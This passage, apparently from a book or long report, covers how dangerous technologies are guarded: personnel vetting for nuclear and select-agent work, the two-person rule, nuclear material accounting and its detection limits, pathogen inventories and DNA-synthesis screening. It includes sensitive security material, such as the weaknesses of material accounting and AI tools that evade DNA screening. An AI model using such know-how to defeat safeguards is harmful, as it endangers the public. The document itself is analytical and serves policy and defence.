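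For now the holders' position prevails. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* (variola is the smallpox virus) states that the committee's members agree on keeping the virus for research on smallpox and on mpox, a related disease. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans to review the question in 2029, or sooner if necessary. Both repositories are subject to inspection every two years. A WHO team that visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked the CDC for a plan to make some improvements.

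## Vetting people and requiring two at a time

A government or laboratory that holds a dangerous technology has to let some of its own people handle it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the American nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material that investigators have been able to reconstruct. Governments and laboratories vet their staff to try to keep out people who might steal or help a thief. In case the vetting fails, they also arrange the most dangerous work so that nobody can do it alone.

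### Certifying people for nuclear duty

The US armed forces run a personnel reliability programme that continually checks the health, conduct and loyalty of people with access to nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) sets out the rules. NATO allies whose troops have access to American weapons must run an equivalent programme.

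Some jobs require stricter checks than others. Pilots, missile crews and others with access and technical knowledge hold "critical" positions, because they could damage a weapon or attempt an unauthorised launch. Crane operators and drivers, who have access but not technical knowledge, hold "controlled" positions. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification.

Screening starts with the background investigation for a security clearance, which investigators repeat every five years. Medical staff read the candidate's health records. The certifying official, who is the unit's commander or reports to the commander, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Candidates also take drug tests and have to show they can learn the job.

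The official then decides whether to certify the candidate. The criteria include mental alertness, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". If a unit needs someone before the investigators have finished, the official can grant interim certification. Guards at the entrance must be able to see that the person's certification is only interim, and two people with interim certification may not work as a pair.

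The military also wants people who will carry out a valid order. Presidents do not go through the reliability programme, and in 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

After certification, officials must observe each person's behaviour often. They may check medical, police, employment and credit records, including those about life off duty. People in the programme must report their own problems and those of their colleagues, such as heavy drinking or a new medicine that causes drowsiness. Those in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

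An official with doubts about someone can suspend that person for up to three months at a time, up to a maximum of a year. Decertification is more serious. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior officer reviews the case. If the reviewer agrees, the decision goes on the person's permanent record. People can return if the problem has gone away. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder, for example, must complete treatment and a year of aftercare, then pass a psychological evaluation.

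According to Pentagon figures for 1977, about 119,000 people were certified and nearly 5,000, or about 4 per cent, were removed. Drug abuse was among the most common reasons for removal. The nuclear forces have shrunk a great deal since then, so these totals indicate only the programme's scale during the Cold War.

The Energy Department, which builds the weapons, ran a parallel programme for its own staff. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* gives the reasons people were removed from it between 1992 and 2000. In most years, fewer than 5 per cent of removals followed conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the other people removed had retired, moved to work that no longer needed the clearance, or run into delays with paperwork. Removal figures show that a programme is active, but not how many disasters it has prevented.

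### Clearing scientists to handle pathogens

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin, such as the anthrax bacterium or ricin, whose possession in the United States requires federal registration. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024.

Everyone who wants access must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. Despite its name, this is an electronic records check, and it is valid for three years. The FBI looks for people in categories that Congress has barred, including:

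- those convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- unlawful drug users, fugitives and people in the country illegally
- anyone whom a court has committed to a mental institution
- members of terrorist organisations, and most nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism.

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about 1 in 235 decisions. Of those refused, seven were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one was refused under the mental-health rule. Four appealed and lost. Refusals had ranged from 10 to 30 a year since 2015.

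The low number of refusals may mean few unsuitable people apply, since those who know they would fail have little reason to try. But a records check can find only what somebody has already recorded, so a scientist with a grudge and no criminal record will pass.

For this reason the government has stricter rules for "Tier 1" agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. In 2024, 119 of the registered organisations were allowed to hold them. Since 2012 each of these organisations has had to judge for itself whether a person is suitable, before granting access and for as long as it lasts.

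The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests that a laboratory check a candidate's past addresses, degrees, jobs and arrests, and ask referees about honesty, emotional stability and vulnerability to coercion. For supervisors, it can also look at staff complaints and turnover. An old arrest need not rule a candidate out, and disclosing it should make a better impression than concealing it.

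The laboratory must monitor people with access and give them a way to report concerns about themselves and each other. If it discovers that someone now falls into a barred category, it must end that person's access immediately and notify the Federal Select Agent Program. According to the Program, staff can also choose to step back from this work during a long illness or other leave, and the laboratory does not have to report this to the government. This makes it easier for someone in difficulty to come forward.

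Laboratory checks are looser than the military ones. The nuclear programme requires an interview and drug tests, while the guidance for laboratories treats both as optional. The laboratory also has a conflict of interest, because it may badly need the specialist it is vetting.

### Why rare insiders are hard to find

Even a good test will mostly flag innocent people when the people it is meant to find are very rare. Suppose an institution has 10,000 staff, one of whom is a malicious insider, and a test catches 90 per cent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average it will flag 0.9 insiders and 499.95 other people, so the chance that a flagged person is the insider is 0.9 divided by 500.85, or about 1 in 556.

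The institution could remove all 501. That would cut the risk from malicious insiders by 90 per cent, but 500 innocent people would lose their jobs. An employer with plenty of applicants may accept this many false alarms when hiring, because it loses little by turning down doubtful candidates. It can hardly dismiss trained staff on the same basis every year.

A second test of the same quality would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. About 26 people would fail both, and the chance that any given one of them was the insider would rise to about 1 in 32. But the chance of missing the insider would also rise, from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. Real tests also tend to be wrong about the same people. A nervous person may do badly in both an interview and a polygraph, and a calm liar may do well in both. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow,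 passed his polygraph tests.

This arithmetic is a good reason to treat a warning sign as grounds for a conversation or a temporary change of duties, not as proof of guilt. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), an earlier instruction on the reliability programme, states that denying or revoking certification is not a punishment. Staff may still see it as one, since a removal stays on the record and can harm a career. If they expect to suffer for admitting a problem, they will keep quiet, and the programme will lose its best source of information.

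It is also hard for vetting to catch people who were trustworthy when hired but later became a threat. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had been a trusted employee for many years. The Federal Select Agent Program warns laboratories that staff may misuse a pathogen after a major life event, or because outsiders coerce or manipulate them.

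### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and reached seven buildings on Capitol Hill.

The FBI first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, whose name soon reached the press. He had not sent the letters, and in 2008 the government paid him millions of dollars in a settlement. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tried the case. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

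The evidence against Ivins included a flask of spores in his charge, which the FBI considered the parent material of the anthrax in the letters. He had also worked unusual hours alone in his laboratory on nights shortly before the two sets of letters went out. Prosecutors also believed he had tried to mislead them by submitting the wrong sample from the flask. Bunn and Sagan think he probably sent the letters. For a motive, they cite accounts that he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in a vaccine he had helped to develop. They doubt he meant to kill, because someone with his skills could have killed many more people.

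The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the scientific evidence, and their February 2011 report weakened one part of this case. The scientists agreed that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but said it did not prove this, because the same mutations might, for instance, have arisen separately in another culture. They concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. They did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the Justice Department replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

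A month later a panel of behavioural experts published its findings on Ivins's psychiatric records, which a court had allowed it to read. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had long been a consultant to the FBI. The panel thought the records supported the case against Ivins, and found that he should never have received a security clearance. He had a long history of mental illness, had stalked a woman and had burgled the houses of a student sorority he was obsessed with. In 2000 he had told a therapist about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel concluded that the army could have found disqualifying behaviour in his medical records if anyone had pursued the matter.

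Such signs are easier to recognise after a crime than before it. Many people have a history of mental illness, and very few of them commit a crime like this. But burglary, stalking and a plan to poison someone are much rarer and more relevant than a diagnosis, and a good vetting programme should have found them. The FBI's records check did not exist in 2001, and it might have missed them anyway, because Ivins had no conviction and no court had committed him to an institution. Later rules on the suitability of staff who work with Tier 1 agents address this gap, but they still depend on somebody asking the right questions. If Ivins was innocent, the person who sent the anthrax letters got past both the vetting and one of the largest investigations in the FBI's history.

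Colleagues do not always act on clear warnings. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombers to his peers and superiors, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. In 2009 he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas. According to Bunn and Sagan, nobody stopped him because removing an officer was slow and laborious, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to move to another base, where others would have to deal with him.

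Nuclear power stations have had a similar failure. Sharif Mobley worked at five American plants between 2002 and 2008 and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required those members to report the remark, but apparently none did. Police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The study examined only saboteurs and did not count harmless employees who had also worried somebody, so this figure does not show that such worries are a good test. It also found that 92 per cent of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. This finding is easier to act on, because employers can reduce the number of angry staff by dealing with complaints and restraining bullying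 managers, without having to identify the one dangerous person.

### Two people and a code

Ivins could work alone at night. The American military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or its critical parts. Two qualified people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

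Requiring two people to act together can greatly reduce the risk of misuse. If one person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon, and the two people in a pair are independent of each other, the chance that both would misuse it is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that when one member of a pair wants to misuse the weapon, one partner in ten would go along, out of friendship, fear or deference to rank. The chance that a pair is dangerous is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times greater than under independence. For an organisation with 1,000 such pairs, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises from about 0.1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

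Conspiracies of insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998, according to Russian officials, a group at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

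Outsiders can also force both members of a pair to cooperate. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together, by holding the managers' families hostage. (Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.) Background checks don't protect against this kind of coercion. Changing the pairs often and keeping the rota secret may help, because then neither a plotter nor a kidnapper knows who will be on duty together.

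The two-person rule is harder to apply to pathogens. A second researcher in the room is another person who could catch the disease, and even an attentive colleague may not notice the theft of a tiny sample.

The military can also require the cooperation of someone outside the room before a nuclear weapon is used. Some weapons have a permissive action link, a coded lock introduced in the 1960s. The people who guard or carry these weapons receive the code from higher command only with an order to use them. Later models of the lock disable themselves after a few wrong attempts, so a thief cannot try every combination. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied soldiers had access to some of those weapons.

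A lock of this kind cannot stop someone who has the code, so the Pentagon treats staff who code and check the related systems for disabling weapons as "critical" too. The lock also offers limited protection against theft, because a thief who cannot set off a bomb might still try to extract its plutonium.

Custodians may be tempted to weaken a lock that could delay them in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

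### Cheating at Malmstrom

The two-person rule works only if each person is willing to challenge or report the other. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of three bases for America's land-based nuclear missiles, had been sending each other the answers to monthly tests, some by text message, instead of reporting the cheating. Investigators had discovered this while looking into drug possession. The Air Force suspended more than 90 officers, about half of the base's launch crews. It later dismissed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned.

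Most of the officers did not need to cheat to pass. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and officers came to believe that anything short of 100 per cent would hurt their careers. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that the pursuit of perfect scores had created a climate of fear. Commanders could then learn almost nothing from near-perfect scores about who knew the job.

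All of these officers had gone through the reliability programme, which selects for integrity and obliges people to report each other. Those who shared answers, or knew about it and kept quiet, put loyalty to their colleagues ahead of that duty. No evidence suggests that any of them would have launched a missile without an order, but the estimate of one partner in ten looks less pessimistic for a group whose members have already broken rules together.

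The scandal came seven years after a bomber crew had unknowingly flown nuclear missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Louisiana, and the Pentagon ordered wide-ranging reviews of its nuclear forces. They produced so many proposals that in 2017 GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* was tracking 247 separate sub-recommendations. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.)

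Guards had cheated in a similar way at Y-12, the weapons plant in Tennessee. A contractor, Wackenhut, earned $2.2 million in bonuses partly for its guards' success in mock attacks. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said the guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded laser "hits" on them, so nobody could score them as dead.

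Bunn and Sagan think that nuclear staff don't break security rules routinely, but do so when the rules seem senseless or get in the way of something their managers reward. They recommend abolishing useless rules and quote an estimate by the security specialist Roger Johnston that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful.

### Whether more guards make a site safer

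After the attacks of September 2001, officials hurried to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to add still more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan, who had earlier studied nuclear accidents, gave three arguments that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

One problem with adding guards is that a new guard may be an insider. Engineers call this a common-mode error, meaning that a single cause defeats both the main protection and its backup. Suppose each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an insider, and one insider is enough to let thieves in. The chance of at least one insider is about 1 per cent with 10 guards and nearly 5 per cent with 50. In one database, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, received extra protection in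 1984 after she sent troops against Sikh separatists. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she did not want to single out a religious community. Two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her that October.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, because when several people share a duty, each may leave it to the others. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at Y-12, setting off one alarm after another. They hammered on the wall of a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of weapons. The guards had grown tired of false alarms, and those inside the building assumed that the pre-dawn noise came from construction workers.

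His third reason is overcompensation. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as storing more material at one site.

Other specialists mostly accepted that guards do not work like backup parts in a machine. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan and applied the point to almost any task that safety or security depends on. The design researcher Don Norman wrote in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that many attempts to improve security, including those by experts, weaken it.

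George Apostolakis, an engineer who specialises in risk, replied in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004) that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security, and that managers should take a risk-informed approach to terrorism. They would estimate which attacks are likely and how much harm each could do, then spend money where it reduces the danger most. Extra guards might then be worthwhile at one site and wasteful at another.

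A computer simulation later supported part of Sagan's argument. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors could make the system less secure as the number of guards grew, and shirking made this effect worse. Overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. The result shows that Sagan's mechanism is coherent, but it does not show how often real sites have had so many guards that adding another does harm.

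That point depends on how much a single guard can do. Each new guard adds a possible thief if any guard can open the vault alone, but a manager can add guards with much less worry if opening it takes two people from different units and a code held elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise custodians to design their systems to withstand a small group of insiders, and to appoint "red teams" to look for ways to defeat those systems. They admit that realistic tests are difficult to arrange, because a surprise raid on armed guards could get someone killed, and guards who know that a test is coming will behave better than usual.

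## Keeping count of nuclear material and pathogens

Vetting and guards make theft less likely, but a custodian also has to find out when these measures fail. In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole highly enriched uranium from the Russian plant where he worked, taking small amounts over several months. The plant accepted losses of up to 3 per cent as normal waste, so its records showed nothing wrong. Police caught him only because he was with neighbours they were arresting over stolen batteries.

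Material accounting means measuring what enters, leaves and remains at a facility in order to detect losses. It works much like a shopkeeper's stocktaking. Staff take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with the closing stock they actually measure. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. In the notation of the IAEA (2022):

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

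PB is the opening stock, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If staff find 517, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

The meaning of those 3 kilograms depends on the form of the material. If a plant holds only separate, numbered objects, such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or a theft. With liquids and powders, every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the equipment, so accountants expect a nonzero MUF even when nothing has been stolen. It can even be negative, which means the plant measured more plutonium than its records show.

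The IAEA judges whether a loss matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for waste during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Inspectors also have to find a loss quickly. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. An annual inventory could therefore reveal a loss many months too late.

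### What an annual balance can detect

Accounting is hardest at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

The accountants have to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations of 80 kilograms each, or about 132 kilograms. A real loss of 132 kilograms would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors would partly hide it in the other half. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations. That is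 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

This balance is almost useless for detecting the theft of enough material for one bomb. The alarm would have about a 6 per cent chance of going off if 8 kilograms were missing, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing.

The example is close to a real plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, revived Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and concluded that little had improved. Japan's electricity companies expect Rokkasho to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2023). With 1 per cent uncertainty, the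 smallest detectable loss would be about 218 kilograms, or 27 significant quantities.

The 1 per cent figure is still the IAEA's published standard for plutonium reprocessing. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the agency set its standards for whole balances in the 1970s and has never revised them. They can still serve as outer limits, but they reflect what plants could achieve decades ago. Lyman took the unchanged 1 per cent as perhaps the best sign that measurement had hardly improved since 1990, but it cannot show that, because the IAEA has not been updating the figure.

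The IAEA does update its targets for single measurements, and these can be used to estimate roughly how much better a modern plant could do. Over a year of measurements, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors, such as that of a scale that always reads slightly high, do not. For a new plant's input tank, the targets for systematic error are 0.1 per cent for volume, 0.2 per cent for sampling and 0.2 per cent for a good laboratory measurement of the plutonium in the sample. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.3 per cent.

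With a measurement error of 0.3 per cent, the standard deviation in the example falls to 24 kilograms and the detectable loss to about 79 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. These figures are optimistic because they ignore errors in measuring the product, the waste and the stock inside the plant. Better instruments help a good deal, but the smallest loss that an annual balance can detect is still far more than one bomb's worth.

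### Frequent balances, seals and cameras

A plant can also draw up its balance more often. Less plutonium passes through between one balance and the next, so the same percentage error corresponds to fewer kilograms. For the plant in the example, with 1 per cent uncertainty:

| Balance | Plutonium handled | One standard deviation | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
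| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

A weekly balance could in principle detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity, as Miller also found. But emptying and cleaning a large plant for a full stocktaking takes about a week, so operators instead estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accounting. Errors in these estimates make the real detection threshold higher than the one in the table.

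Frequent balances are also less effective against a patient thief. Someone who took half a kilogram a week would stay far below the weekly threshold and have 26 kilograms after a year. Accountants can add up the weekly results to look for a trend, but systematic errors also accumulate in the total.

Inspectors have nevertheless found the method worth using. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, describes how it was introduced at a Japanese site with four large plutonium facilities, where inspectors could not be highly confident that standard accounting would detect a diversion in time. At Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai, experts combined the method with more accurate volume measurements and continuous monitoring of the solutions, according to the American government laboratory PNNL (2010).

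The British reprocessing plant Thorp shows both the value and the limits of accounting. In 2001 its operator and European inspectors described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. In 2005 the operator disclosed that a broken pipe had been leaking for about nine months. According to Lyman, the spilled liquid contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed a problem before any safety alarm went off, but only after about eight months. The plutonium had stayed inside the building, but a theft on that scale might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

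Seals and cameras reduce the need to remeasure nuclear material. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot stop a thief, and electronic seals also record when it was opened. Cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A thief would have to empty four to get one significant quantity. The IAEA's sampling formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where n is the number of containers to measure, N the total number, D the number emptied and β the accepted chance of missing all the emptied ones. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to measure 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), or 528 containers, at every visit. They can measure far fewer if the seals on containers they have already measured are intact.

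Japan's government responds to concerns about material unaccounted for (MUF) by pointing to seals and surveillance. *Data*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, stresses that yearly shortfalls that are each below one significant quantity may together exceed it. Both points are fair. Seals and cameras work well for containers in a store but are much less useful for tracking liquid in a pipe. When a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material again.

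### Shortfalls that took years to explain

Poor record-keeping can leave even a large loss unexplained for decades. In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission checked the stocks of NUMEC, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that processed highly enriched uranium for reactor fuel. After officials allowed for known losses, more than 90 kilograms was still unaccounted for, or over three significant quantities. The commission had relied largely on charging companies for any uranium they lost, which gave them a reason to be careful but did not produce reliable records.

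NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, attributed the shortfall to ordinary processing losses. Some CIA officials came to believe that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. Shapiro had close ties to Israel, but he always denied diverting any uranium, and prosecutors never charged him. In 1978 congressional auditors reviewed the earlier investigations and could not determine whether any had been diverted. Uranium does collect in pipes, filters and waste, so processing losses could explain the shortfall, but NUMEC's records were too poor to rule out diversion.

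More plutonium was missing at Tokai, but the suspicion was much weaker. Lyman reports that in January 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative shortfall of 206 kilograms of plutonium since the plant opened in 1977, about 25 significant quantities. The shortfall was the difference between the estimated amount of plutonium in the spent fuel and the amount the plant measured when the fuel arrived. If the estimates were too high, some of the plutonium counted as missing had never existed.

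A few months later Japan said that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 12 had remained in the metal casing of the fuel and 29 had decayed into another element, americium. That left 59 kilograms unaccounted for, more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure. No evidence of diversion has emerged, but the episode shows that a custodian can operate for a long time without being able to prove that nothing is missing.

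A neighbouring fuel factory did find much of its missing plutonium. By 1994 its MUF had reached about 69 kilograms, mostly powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it. The factory's instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 per cent, or roughly 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in 1996 reported that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

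Countries with nuclear weapons also have large discrepancies in their accounts. In 1996 the US Energy Department published its plutonium accounts going back to the 1940s, which showed a cumulative difference of 2.8 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities. The department attributed it mainly to measurement errors and to poor estimates of production and waste in the early decades. That explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it by measuring the plutonium again.

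### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

Warheads are much easier to count than plutonium solution. Each is a separate object with a serial number, so a measurement error cannot explain a missing one. The US Air Force still lost track of six in August 2007.

Airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana, for disposal. They were supposed to take only missiles whose nuclear warheads had already been removed. Minot kept armed and unarmed missiles in the same storage area, and on 29 August a crew collected six armed missiles by mistake, along with six unarmed ones. Several people then skipped or botched the checks that would have revealed the error. A member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the unarmed ones.

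The B-52 sat at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. The next day it flew to Barksdale, where several more hours passed before airmen unloading it noticed the warheads. Nobody at Minot had noticed that the missiles were missing, although they had left storage about 36 hours earlier.

The warheads were always on an Air Force base or aircraft, and no evidence suggests that anyone meant to take them. But for those 36 hours the records gave the wrong location for the warheads, and nobody checked the records against what was on the aircraft. In March 2008 the Pentagon disclosed that it had also sent Taiwan four nose-cone parts for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. The parts had been there for well over a year. That June the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, forced out both the civilian head of the Air Force and its most senior general.

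### Why counting fails for pathogens

Material accounting depends on the amount of plutonium staying the same unless somebody adds or removes some, apart from slow radioactive decay, which accountants can calculate. Bacteria, however, multiply by themselves, and viruses multiply in living cells, so a scientist can take a tiny sample from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the original looking untouched. The laboratory's count will still be correct after the theft, much as copying an AI model's weights leaves the original file in place.

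Pathogens also have no useful equivalent of the significant quantity. A thief may need only one successful removal, rather than many visits to collect 8 kilograms. The quantity in a laboratory's freezer is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Toxins such as ricin are an exception because they do not reproduce, and American rules require laboratories to record how much they hold.

Laboratories keep inventories of vials. A missing vial is worth investigating, and a record of who opened the freezer can help after a theft. But these lists have often been incomplete. In February 2009, after the FBI had named Bruce Ivins as the sender of the anthrax letters, the army's institute at Fort Detrick suspended most of its work to check its stocks. Staff found more than 9,000 vials that were not in the database. Many had been left behind by researchers who no longer worked there.

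On 1 July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room at the US National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as smallpox among hundreds of other old samples. The vials appeared to date from the 1950s. The CDC took them to Atlanta and found live virus in two. It destroyed the vials in February 2015, with WHO representatives watching.

For three decades the United States had told the world that its only smallpox virus was in Atlanta. This was an honest mistake, because nobody responsible for the virus knew about the vials. They were not kept in a high-security laboratory, and anyone who recognised the label could have taken one without any inventory showing the loss. Labels are not always reliable either. In 2021 a worker cleaning out a freezer in Pennsylvania found vials marked "smallpox", but CDC tests showed they contained the harmless relative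 used in the vaccine.

Scientists have since made horsepox, a virus related to smallpox, from synthetic DNA, so guarding the vials no longer guarantees exclusive possession.

### Screening orders for DNA

Attention has therefore turned to companies that make DNA to order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

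A company that screens its DNA orders checks who the customer is and whether they belong to a genuine institution. It also uses software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a close match, a specialist asks what the customer needs the DNA for, and the company may refuse the order or report it to the authorities. Most matches have an innocent explanation, since vaccine researchers need the same genes.

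Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and follow a common protocol. Customers can still go to companies outside the consortium, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Screening can also fail. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a test approved by the FBI. The researchers did not make the virus, but the test showed that the checks were easy to get past.

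AI also makes DNA screening harder. Software that looks for similarity to known threats may miss a protein that does the same harm with a different sequence, and AI tools can now design such proteins. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that several companies' software had missed redesigned toxins. After the developers improved it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs judged most likely to work. The team tested this on computers and did not make the toxins. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on tests that included evading DNA screening. They also stress that practical laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier, so evading screening would not be enough to produce a weapon.

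At the start of 2026, no American law required every DNA company to screen its orders. A 2024 White House policy would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline and had published no replacement by the end of the year. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make screening compulsory.

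Britain has had guidance on screening since 2024, but companies do not have to follow it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require sellers to screen orders for DNA of concern. Even if all these proposals passed, national rules would leave gaps, because a customer refused in one country can try a company in another.

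## Accidents inside trusted institutions

A custodian with loyal staff and accurate records can still cause a disaster by mistake. Outsiders have to judge its competence mainly from accidents and near misses, but this evidence is incomplete because custodians kept some of the worst cases secret for years.

### Two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina

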